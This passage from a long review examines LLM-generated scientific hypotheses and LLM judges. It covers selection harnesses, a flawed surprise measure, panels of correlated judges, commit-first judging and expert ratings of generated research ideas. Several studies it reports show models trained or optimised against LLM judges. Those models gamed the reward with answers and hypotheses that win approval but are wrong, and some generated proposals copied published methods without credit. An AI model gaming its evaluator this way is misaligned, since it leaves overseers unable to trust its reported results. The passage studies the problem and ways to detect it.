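The last method scored low because the claims Sonnet was most confident about were mostly ones the panel also expected. Choosing 10 at random from the drafts in the second row would have given an average precision of about 75% and an excess truth of 1.32. The second call therefore improved both measures without any new information.

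Sonnet tended to keep claims that the panel doubted, but it is unclear how, and it apparently did not follow the rule as written. When Yang and Shi separately asked it to rate all the claims, it gave a probability of at least 55% to only 27% of those it had kept, compared with 45% of those it had rejected. Only five of its 24 selection replies mentioned other models, and in one of those it said it had not estimated their ratings.

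The gain also depends on a few recurring claims. The 240 selected hypotheses contained only 93 different claims, and leaving out the ten that contributed most would have removed nearly all of the gain over the original direct runs. The largest contribution came from the claim about edges 0 and 2, which direct generation often proposed and the new harness avoided. The panel gave this claim a 97% chance of being true, so each appearance lowered the score by almost a full point, although the claim missed the threshold by only 0.07. About 60% of the gain came from true claims and the rest from avoiding false ones, most of which also narrowly missed the threshold.

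The 90% interval for the gain is 1.30 to 2.25 if only the runs vary, but 0.38 to 3.30 if the set of claims varies too. When Yang and Shi replace the panel's probabilities with Sonnet's own and let both the runs and the claims vary, the gain is no longer clearly above zero. They tested the full harness only with Sonnet and only on NAS-Bench-201. They also applied its rule to claims that GPT had already written. On NAS-Bench-201, the rule did better than choosing the most likely claims, but on HPOBench it did not.

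The harness needed no outside feedback when it ran, but its rule came from optimisation against the table. The score was the number of true hypotheses that other models had rated below 50%. Opus never saw which hypotheses were true, but it saw the average score of each harness it had tried, and it wrote the rule in the last of three rounds. The success therefore does not show that a model can discover a good selection rule by consulting only its own opinion.

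Including surprise in the score also mattered. When Yang and Shi optimised a third harness for the number of true hypotheses alone, it produced safer claims that other models already considered likely. Compared with direct generation, it had almost the same precision and produced no more surprising truths.

### A surprise measure that favoured one direction

Yang and Shi discovered only later that the score behind the selection rule had a flaw. The score counted a true hypothesis as surprising if the panel gave it a probability below 50%. They had asked the panel only how likely the effect was to be higher under the condition, and for claims that the effect was lower, they subtracted the answer from 100.

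That subtraction ignores the third possibility, that the condition makes no meaningful difference. Suppose the panel assigns a 20% chance to a higher effect, 10% to a lower effect and 70% to no difference. A claim that the effect is lower should have a probability of 10%, but the subtraction gives 80%. If that claim turns out to be true, the measure treats a very surprising result as expected.

The panel expected no difference in most cases, so the measure gave no credit to any true claim of a lower effect. Such claims made up 57% of true claims about NAS-Bench-201 and 54% of those about HPOBench.

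The flawed measure produced a false result in another experiment. Yang and Shi let the generators design 100 small tests and read the outcomes before proposing hypotheses. This appeared to raise the number of surprising truths per run from 1.08 to 2.12 for Opus on NAS-Bench-201, and to help both Claude models on HPOBench. The finding passed three rounds of tests whose criteria Yang and Shi had written down in advance.

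An outside audit then questioned how the researchers had asked for the probabilities, and they reproduced its figures from their stored data. On HPOBench, saying that raising a setting helps more when another setting is high is equivalent to saying that lowering it helps less. The measure gave these two wordings opposite labels in at least 41 of 60 cases. The small tests had led Opus to claim a higher effect more often, up from 27% to 53% on NAS-Bench-201, and this shift explained 1.02 of its apparent gain of 1.04.

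Yang and Shi asked the panel again, this time for the probabilities of all three outcomes. More than 90% of the true claims of a lower effect now counted as surprising. With the corrected measure, the gain disappeared in three of the four combinations of Claude model and table, and the fourth was inconclusive. Writing down the criteria in advance had prevented Yang and Shi from adjusting the analysis afterwards, but had also committed them to a faulty measure. They could have found the problem before the experiment by counting how many true claims of each direction could earn credit.

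The small tests had some real effects. GPT's excess truth was higher when Yang and Shi gave it the true outcomes than when they shuffled or withheld them. Its precision also rose slightly on HPOBench, although drafting 40 claims and keeping the 10 most likely worked about as well and used fewer resources. On NAS-Bench-201, its precision fell from 69% to 50%.

Sonnet's precision on NAS-Bench-201 fell further, from 79% to 45%, even though the measurements it read were accurate. Each test showed the effect of an edit on one cell, but each hypothesis was about the average effect over thousands of cells. Sonnet often based its claims on an unusual cell instead of its own knowledge. When its tests contradicted the direction it had considered more likely, only 24% of its claims were true, compared with 56% when the tests supported that direction.

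*AutoDiscovery* (2025) introduced a different measure of surprise that has a similar problem. The system tests each hypothesis on data and uses the resulting change in a language model's belief as the reward for its search. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, found that the system could earn this reward repeatedly for essentially the same discovery. For example, once a search has found that people who sleep little catch more colds, it should not be surprising that people who sleep longer catch fewer. But a model that has not been given the first result may still count the second as a surprise.

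When Agarwal and colleagues gave the model the 25 most similar earlier results before measuring its beliefs, the number of surprising hypotheses in a search of 200 fell by about 37%. This is a net figure, because some hypotheses became surprising only once the model had those results. Experts considered earlier findings informative for 30% of the hypotheses that the system had rated surprising in neuroscience, and 25% in social science.

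Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search. Agarwal and colleagues also had to filter out hypotheses that earlier results had made predictable and favour those unlike any already tested. With both changes, the searches accumulated about 31% more surprise by the corrected measure.

### Precision on a checkable subset

Even the corrected score for excess truth would not have reliably exposed the judge-optimised harness. That harness raised R by 0.88 for Sonnet and by 1.04 for GPT on NAS-Bench-201, although most of its hypotheses were false. A false claim lowers the score only slightly if the panel gave it a low probability. Suppose one generator makes ten claims, the panel gives each a 10% chance of being true, and two are true. Another makes ten claims, the panel gives each an 80% chance, and nine are true. Both have an excess truth of 1, but the first has a precision of 20% and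 the second 90%.

Yang and Shi therefore recommend reporting precision on a checkable subset alongside any score for judged quality or surprise. Someone using a loop to propose hypotheses about sleep could also run it on questions that a study has already answered, provided the model has not seen the results. If precision is much lower than with a plain request for hypotheses, the loop is probably optimising for the judge's approval. This check doesn't require a judge, and looking up the answers takes almost no effort.

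The judge-optimised harness offers some evidence that such a warning carries over from one subject to another. Yang and Shi developed the harness on NAS-Bench-201, where precision fell, and precision then fell by a similar proportion on HPOBench. In a small test on an unpublished table from another domain, precision fell from 40% to 3%, the rate expected from random guessing. But that table, like the two benchmarks, contained results about models. It is unknown whether a fall in precision on such results would predict one in biology, and a good result on an easy subset would be weak evidence about harder questions.

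The check also works best when it is held out, because a loop that optimises for precision on the subset can propose only safe claims. *HypoSpace* addresses this with test problems about causal graphs, three-dimensional block structures and gene interactions, in which several hypotheses can fit the same observations. A program checks each answer, and the scores also measure how many of the answers are different and how much of the full set of valid hypotheses the model finds. A generator therefore cannot do well by repeating one safe answer.

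## A model trained on its own verdicts, and panels of other judges

Yang and Shi's optimiser changed a generator's instructions but not its weights. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, instead trained models on their own verdicts, with no outside information. The task was school arithmetic, where every question has a known answer. Those answers were not used in training, so they could serve as a held-out check.

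### Arithmetic with a hidden answer key

The questions came from GSM8K, a set of word problems with whole-number answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. The same model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. Training taught the model to prefer passing answers over failing answers to the same question. Each of the three runs had two rounds of this.

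On 1,319 other questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy still did not change measurably.

An accuracy of 0.20 is very low for this model, which solves 93% of such problems when it can reason first. Zhou deliberately suppressed the reasoning by turning off the model's thinking mode and requiring a reply with only a final answer and a trace of the working. This produced many wrong answers without changing the questions. The setup is artificial, but it imitates a model working at the limit of its ability, as models usually are when they propose new hypotheses.

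As a control, Zhou repeated the training but used the true answers to choose which answer the model should prefer. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from the training method. However, the accuracy gain was small, so the model might not have learned much arithmetic from this training under any judge.

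The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before, so the model had not simply learned to write more. They were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic errors.

### What a pass rate is made of

A judge can pass right answers and wrong ones, so

pass rate = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the accuracy, r is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Before training, these were 0.209, 0.964 and 0.651, which gives 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716. Only 28% of the accepted answers were right.

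In one of the three runs, training raised w to 0.906 and left a and r almost unchanged. The pass rate was therefore about 0.92, and only 21% of the accepted answers were right. Someone who relied on the judge to filter answers would have been worse off after training than before.

Subtracting the accuracy from the pass rate gives the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

gap = (1 − a) × w − a × (1 − r)

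This is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. It is largest when the judge accepts everything, and then it equals 1 − a. The table compares this ceiling, based on accuracy before training, with the gaps that Zhou found:

| Setting | Starting accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
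| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

Accurate models had small gaps mainly because they gave few wrong answers. When Qwen3-4B could reason, the judge still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, so a small gap is weak evidence that a judge catches errors.

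Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable, but if a is the current accuracy, the gap can never exceed 1 − a, because no pass rate can exceed 1. The ceiling is a real prediction only if a is the starting accuracy, because it then assumes that training does not make the model worse, which can be false. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two smaller Qwen models on the same kind of problem against separate, fixed judges. Under one judge, the accuracy of the smaller of the two models fell from 0.33 to 0.02, while the judge came to accept practically all of its answers. The gap reached about 0.98, far above the ceiling of 0.67 calculated from the starting accuracy.

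A judge can overstate the accuracy of hypotheses by as much as that of arithmetic done without reasoning. Under Yang and Shi's judge-optimised harness, 28% of Opus's hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201 were true, so a judge that called them all true would have overstated their precision by 72 percentage points.

### Repeats with other models and rewards

Reward hacking did not happen in every run. When Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, was both generator and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of Zhou's five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy did not change measurably in any of the five.

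Across the 12 pairings of model and judge in Wang's experiments, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, although acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it. Training on the true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, but the smaller model's gain of 2.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero. We can therefore attribute the lack of progress to the judges only for the larger model.

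More accurate judges were harder to fool in Wang's tests, but even the best one accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training. One such answer correctly stated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks without checkable answers. Models trained against small judges eventually earned very high scores from them, while a much larger judge's scores fell. Judges that reasoned before scoring reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

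Some methods skip the verdict and reward a model for being certain of its answers. In a set of tests in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026), accuracy under four versions of this reward peaked at 73–76%, then fell to 0–15%. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based on a simplified model in which training on one problem also affects the answers to others. With few problems, self-reward only makes the model more certain of each answer. Above a threshold number of problems, the model gives the same answer to all of them, so its self-assessed reward approaches the maximum while its accuracy falls to chance.

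### Judges from other families

To test whether a different judge would help, Zhou gave Qwen3-4B's answers to judges that had played no part in its training, and also formed a panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three did. These are the results from one run:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after | Right answers accepted, after |
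|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Panel of three, unanimous | 44% | 55% | 64% |

Averaged over three runs, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. The panel's strictness came mostly from Llama, which also rejected about a third of the right answers. On 255 questions, the trained model gave a wrong answer that passed all three judges when the earlier answer had not. On 117 of these, the earlier answer had passed none of the judges.

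Errors transferred less between judges in Wang's experiments. Wrong answers that fooled a small Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some of those that fooled two larger Qwen judges also fooled the Llama judge. How much errors transfer therefore depends on the judges and on how the model was trained.

Requiring judges to agree unanimously helps less than it seems to, because the same wrong answers tend to fool all of them. Suppose half of all wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If the judges erred independently, all three would accept a given wrong answer 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. But because they tend to accept the same plausible answers, the rate is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5%. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate rises to 0.9³ ≈ 73%.

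Zhou proves a general version of this. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it is, then a panel of those judges is too, under any voting rule where an extra vote in favour never turns acceptance into rejection. Such rules include majority votes, unanimity and weighted votes with positive weights. When answers become plausible enough to convince every judge, the panel accepts them under any of these rules.

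The proof assumes that all the judges respond to a single shared signal, so it does not cover a panel where one member checks something else, such as a program that redoes the arithmetic. Real judges only partly fit the assumption. Their acceptances of wrong answers had correlations of 0.29 to 0.38, and they unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers in this run, when about 497 would be expected if they had erred independently.

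Using the panel's verdict as the training reward did not help either. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Mahmoud and colleagues detected reward hacking using the unanimous verdicts of a panel of judges from three developers, but stated that they did not treat these verdicts as ground truth. If the panel shared some of the training judge's errors, the experiment would have missed any reward hacking that exploited those errors.

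### Counting independent judges

The answers in Zhou's experiment had been optimised to fool one of the judges, whereas Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges err together on ordinary material. Nine models from seven developers labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as correct.

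The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. To see what this costs, score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and average the scores of k judges on the same item. If each score has variance V and each pair of judges has an error correlation of φ, the k variances and k(k − 1) covariances combine to give

variance of the average = (kV + k(k − 1)φV) / k² = V(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

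The average of n independent judges would have a variance of V/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel, the effective number of judges is n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding judges with the same correlation would never make the panel equivalent to three independent judges. Halving the correlation would raise the effective number for nine judges to 3.5.

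The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying the best judge requires knowing some correct answers. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step increased the correlation to 0.456.

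People disagreed about many of the sentences, so the majority label was not clearly correct, but this could explain only part of the problem. The effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

Using judges from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. The correlation averaged 0.39 for pairs from different developers, compared with about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers.

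*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges that chose the better of two answers. The formula gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 effective judges. The ten judges were five small open models with two prompts each, and they averaged only 63% accuracy on a sample of 400 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% on the same sample, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

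A higher effective number does not guarantee better verdicts. The three frontier models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11 judges that had an effective number of 3.8. In another test, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference labels to concentrate the errors in a subgroup of judges. The effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's verdicts became less reliable.

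Correlated judges can also make a comparison of two systems look too certain. With samples of 100 questions from one category, treating ten judges' votes as 1,000 separate observations gave a statistically significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% when counting each question once. The same mistake could make one generator's hypotheses look reliably more novel than another's when the judges just have similar tastes.

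A judge with a different design may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no reasoning. On the questions where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, whereas about 50% would have done so if their errors had been independent. Some of these may not be real errors, since the judges tended to give lower ratings than people, possibly because the people followed unwritten conventions.

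### Making the judge answer first

Qwen3-4B could have caught most of the wrong arithmetic, because it could solve the problems itself. Zhou first told it to recompute the answer and reject the candidate answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the candidate only if they matched. It then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could see the candidate in both cases.

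This test had only 128 answers, so 1.2% is probably a single mistake. But when Zhou hid the candidate completely and had the judge solve all 1,319 problems, the judge accepted about 1% of the wrong answers both before and after the generator's training. Committing first also worked with a Llama judge, which accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

A judge that works out its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, about 7% here. A rate of 71.9% means the candidate was influencing the judge's supposedly independent calculation. The rate under the new rule was well below 7% because different arithmetic errors rarely produce the same number.

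Extra computation may explain some of the improvement. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could use up to 2,048 tokens to reason.

Rewarding the model with the verdict of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the candidate answer prevented the inflation. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from three training runs with Qwen3-4B. This made the score reliable, but the generator's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same.

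The method depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. Zhou also used judges to pick the best of 16 programs written by a small model, and compared their verdicts with hidden tests. Answering first reduced the gap between verdicts and test results from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. For a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own programs were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

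A much stronger judge can have the same problem. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write short programs and repeatedly kept those that scored best on visible tests and with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals of numbers. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests. The judge noticed the faulty line, which merged intervals that did not touch, but praised it. When the judge had to write its own program first, no faulty program scored that highly in either run.

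On a second task, reading durations written as text, having the judge answer first increased the number of faulty programs that scored highly from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program accepted invalid text, and programs with the same error matched it. In one run, the final programs scored 0.667 on the hidden tests, exactly the same as the judge's own program.

Gozel suggests checking beforehand whether the judge can solve the task. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three separate attempts, so the perfect result there may have been partly luck. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it all three times. As an ordinary judge, it gave high scores to only four faulty programs. The study was small, with four tasks, and Gozel is founding a company to assess automated judges, but the findings agree with Zhou's result for small models. Gozel also examined the default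 settings of eight popular evaluation tools. None of the 24 relevant judges committed to an answer first, and nine used the instruction to recompute that had failed in Zhou's test.

### Hypotheses with no single answer

Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research, and Gozel excludes subjective tasks because committing to an answer has no clear meaning there. In the example about sleep and colds, if the judge first wrote that short sleep weakens the immune response and then accepted only matching hypotheses, it would reject every other explanation, including any that were new and true. A match would also be weak evidence that a hypothesis was true if the generator and judge had learned the same mistaken idea from the same papers.

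A judge could instead commit to answers about parts of a hypothesis before reading it. For example, it might have to decide whether short sleep increases a certain bacterium in the nose, reduces it or makes no difference. This would catch some claims that contradict what the judge knows, but with only three possible answers, a wrong answer from the judge would match the generator's wrong answer much more often than in arithmetic. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time. If its errors are split evenly between the two wrong options, it will match a wrong claim 20% of the time, and if it shares the generator's misconceptions, up to 40%. The judge would also reject true claims it did not expect, which are often the ones worth finding.

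A judge can also commit to criteria, instead of an answer, before it compares two answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers to a wide range of requests, chosen so that the worse answer often looked better. Judges that wrote their own criteria picked the answer people preferred 47% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With criteria written by people, the same judges did so 73% to 85% of the time. Generating more criteria or refining them repeatedly did not close the gap.

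One request in the test was for a program to convert every database query from one language to another, which is not realistic. The human criteria required an answer to admit this. The model wrote its criteria as if the task were possible, so the judge rejected an honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case. Writing the criteria first had locked in the judge's misunderstanding, much as committing to a faulty program did in Gozel's test.

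Criteria from outside the model worked better in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025). Another model extracted research goals, and ten criteria for each goal, from published papers. Qwen3-30B then learned to write research plans for these goals, while a frozen copy of it judged the plans using the criteria, which only the judge saw. Machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time.

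Training could still raise the judge's scores without improving the plans. After about 120 steps, its scores kept rising but began to diverge from those of a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, and the plans accumulated unnecessary detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. The experts still preferred its plans to the original model's on feasibility only 36% of the time, because its plans were more complicated.

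The experts rated the plans without carrying them out, and the criteria came from papers written after researchers had found a workable approach. No such paper exists for a new hypothesis. A judge using criteria from similar studies could notice that a plan to test the sleep hypothesis has no control group, but could not tell from them whether the bacteria cause the colds.

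## Generated research ideas rated and carried out by scientists

Yang and Shi could look up which hypotheses were true because other researchers had already run every experiment in their tables. For most research ideas, someone has to run the experiments first. In two linked studies, researchers at Stanford University had experts rate written proposals, some by researchers and some by a language model, and then had other researchers carry out 43 of the proposals.

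### How the agent chose its ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were new ways of prompting language models, which kept the projects cheap enough to carry out later. They covered seven topics, including coding, factuality and safety. Each researcher wrote one proposal, spending 5.5 hours on average, and the agent supplied another on the same topic.

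The agent searched for papers on each topic, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and expanded the rest into full proposals. Claude then ranked the proposals in a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs proposals with similar scores and gives a point to the one Claude prefers. The top proposals after five rounds went to the reviewers. This is best-of-n selection by pairwise comparison, and no critic sent proposals back for revision.

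Si and colleagues chose Claude as the judge after testing it on ICLR 2024 submissions that they had rewritten as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. It did much worse on the ideas in the study. Of the ideas that the reviewers' scores put in the best or worst quarter, Claude's ranking placed only 53.3% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. But the reviewers agreed with one another only 56.1% of the time on a similar measure, so their scores were a noisy standard.

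Si also picked 49 of the generated proposals by hand. Only 17 of them were among the 49 that Claude's ranking had put forward.

### Ratings of the written proposals

A group of 79 researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing where they came from. A language model had rewritten every proposal in the same style, and in a small test, experts who tried to tell the generated ones from the human ones were right only half the time. These are the average scores out of 10:

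| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by researchers | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 5.13 | 4.68 |
| Generated, ranked by Claude | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 5.47 | 4.85 |
| Generated, picked by Si | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.55 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues found that the generated ideas were rated significantly more novel than the human ones, whether they counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The ideas ranked by Claude did not differ significantly from the human ones in feasibility, expected effectiveness or overall score.

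The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers seem to have given little weight to feasibility. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility.

### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

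Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning its source. Of these ideas, 19 came from researchers and 24 from the agent. The participants spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running experiments and describing the results in a four-page paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who did not know the source of the ideas either, scored the finished projects:

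| Metric | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | Change | Generated ideas, proposal | Generated ideas, carried out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

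The generated ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four metrics. The generated ideas started significantly ahead on all four and finished behind, but none of the final differences was significant when each idea counted once. When each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the final differences in excitement, effectiveness and overall score are significant, but the difference in novelty is not. However, each project had four or five reviews, and reviews of the same project are not independent. There is therefore good evidence that the generated ideas' scores fell more, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas turned out better.

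Regressional Goodhart in the first reviewers' scores does not easily explain the drop, because the generated ideas were chosen before any reviews and researchers were randomly assigned which ones to carry out. Claude's ranking could still have contributed by favouring proposals that read better than they work. Neither study included generated ideas picked at random, so we cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of how Claude writes proposals.

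An idea's score as a proposal mostly predicted its score as a finished project only weakly, much as judged novelty poorly predicted later impact in Jiang's test. For generated ideas, the correlation between excitement scores at the two stages was moderately negative. This is uncertain with only 24 ideas, but funding the proposals rated most exciting might have produced worse results than choosing at random.

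### What the first reviewers missed

Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a generated idea for reducing bias would make a solid conference paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that they might not. Reviewers who saw the completed experiments could see that a generated method for making models more empathetic barely improved on a basic prompt asking for empathy, and that another method needed a lot of computation. They also noticed unsuitable metrics and missing comparisons with established methods, which reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned.

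The participants might have made the generated ideas worse by changing them. Si and colleagues allowed changes only to experimental details, such as the choice of dataset, and checked each one. Human ideas underwent an average of 2.9 changes and generated ideas 3.1, and reviewers rated the projects as almost equally faithful to the original proposals. However, six generated ideas, and no human ones, had called for ratings by people, which the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The first reviewers of one of these ideas had been excited partly by its planned analysis by native speakers of several languages. When Si and colleagues left out all six, the scores of the generated ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The participants working on generated ideas spent fewer hours on them than those working on human ideas, 94 compared with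 113, though they knew their topics slightly better.

A second objection is that the two groups of reviewers judged different things, since only the later group saw results. But the human ideas went through the same change of reviewers, and their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness hardly moved. A stricter second review should have lowered the scores of both the human and the AI ideas.

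The fall in novelty ratings is harder to interpret, since running an experiment does not make a method less new. Disappointing results may have lowered reviewers' opinions of every aspect of a project, or the proposals may have used unfamiliar terms for methods that looked ordinary once implemented.

All the generated proposals had gone through the same procedure, so the study tests how well experts can judge ideas from proposals alone. It did not vary the number of revision rounds and cannot show whether further revision would widen the gap. The ideas came from a 2024 model and concerned only prompting, so the size of the drop may differ for current models and other fields.

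*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a small test that is closer to what a self-refinement loop does. It used 26 pairs, each containing the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge reading only the final text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to retrieved literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but the judge had no experimental evidence that they were.

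### Repeated and borrowed ideas

Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent wrote on each topic were distinct. Si and colleagues converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its text, and counted it as a duplicate if its cosine similarity to an earlier idea exceeded 0.8 (identical texts score 1). Each batch contained fewer new ideas than the last, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them.

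Repetition among generated ideas limits how much selection can gain. Si and colleagues generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but so many were repeats that choosing the best was equivalent to choosing from 200. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 4,000 independent ideas lies about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 200 about 2.7.

Generated ideas can also repeat published work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that 50 generated research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. The documents were 36 new proposals made with Si and colleagues' code, four proposals Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist system. The experts concluded that 18 documents (36%) either copied a method outright or took a large part of it from two or three earlier papers without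 credit. The people who wrote the earlier papers confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents).

One confirmed case was a method for measuring how uncertain a model is, published as an example in Si and colleagues' study. It matched a 2023 paper step by step, with a "resonance graph" where the paper had a "weighted adjacency matrix". The original reviewers gave it an average of 6 out of 10, well above the typical score, and did not notice the match.

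The agent's automatic novelty check had passed it too. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the methods of 480 published papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when it was given the original paper, but only 51.3% when it had to search for the original, as these systems normally do. Finding the original was therefore harder than recognising the copy.

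Experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the expert's similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale. All 50 documents came from models, so the study has no comparable rate for human proposals. Still, its results make the higher novelty ratings less impressive.

### Ideas rated by the authors of the original papers

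*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, whose raters knew the background of each idea unusually well because it came from their own papers. A model extracted the question and relevant background from each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses to answer each question. The researchers asked the paper's authors to rate five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

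Models that do not reason before answering tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Models from the same company were no more alike in their hypotheses than models from different companies. Reasoning models' hypotheses covered a wider range, and Bao and colleagues could not distinguish their diversity from that of human authors' hypotheses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a reasoning model, so the finding that 200 of its 4,000 ideas were distinct may overstate how much current models repeat themselves.

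Even the reasoning models seldom proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or no relationship. In the example about sleep and colds, a null hypothesis might be that short sleep makes no difference among people with the same level of stress. Human authors proposed few null hypotheses, and every model proposed fewer, including two that could search the web. Bao and colleagues suggest that models rarely see null hypotheses in training because scientists seldom publish null results. Selecting ideas for excitement would probably make null hypotheses even less common.

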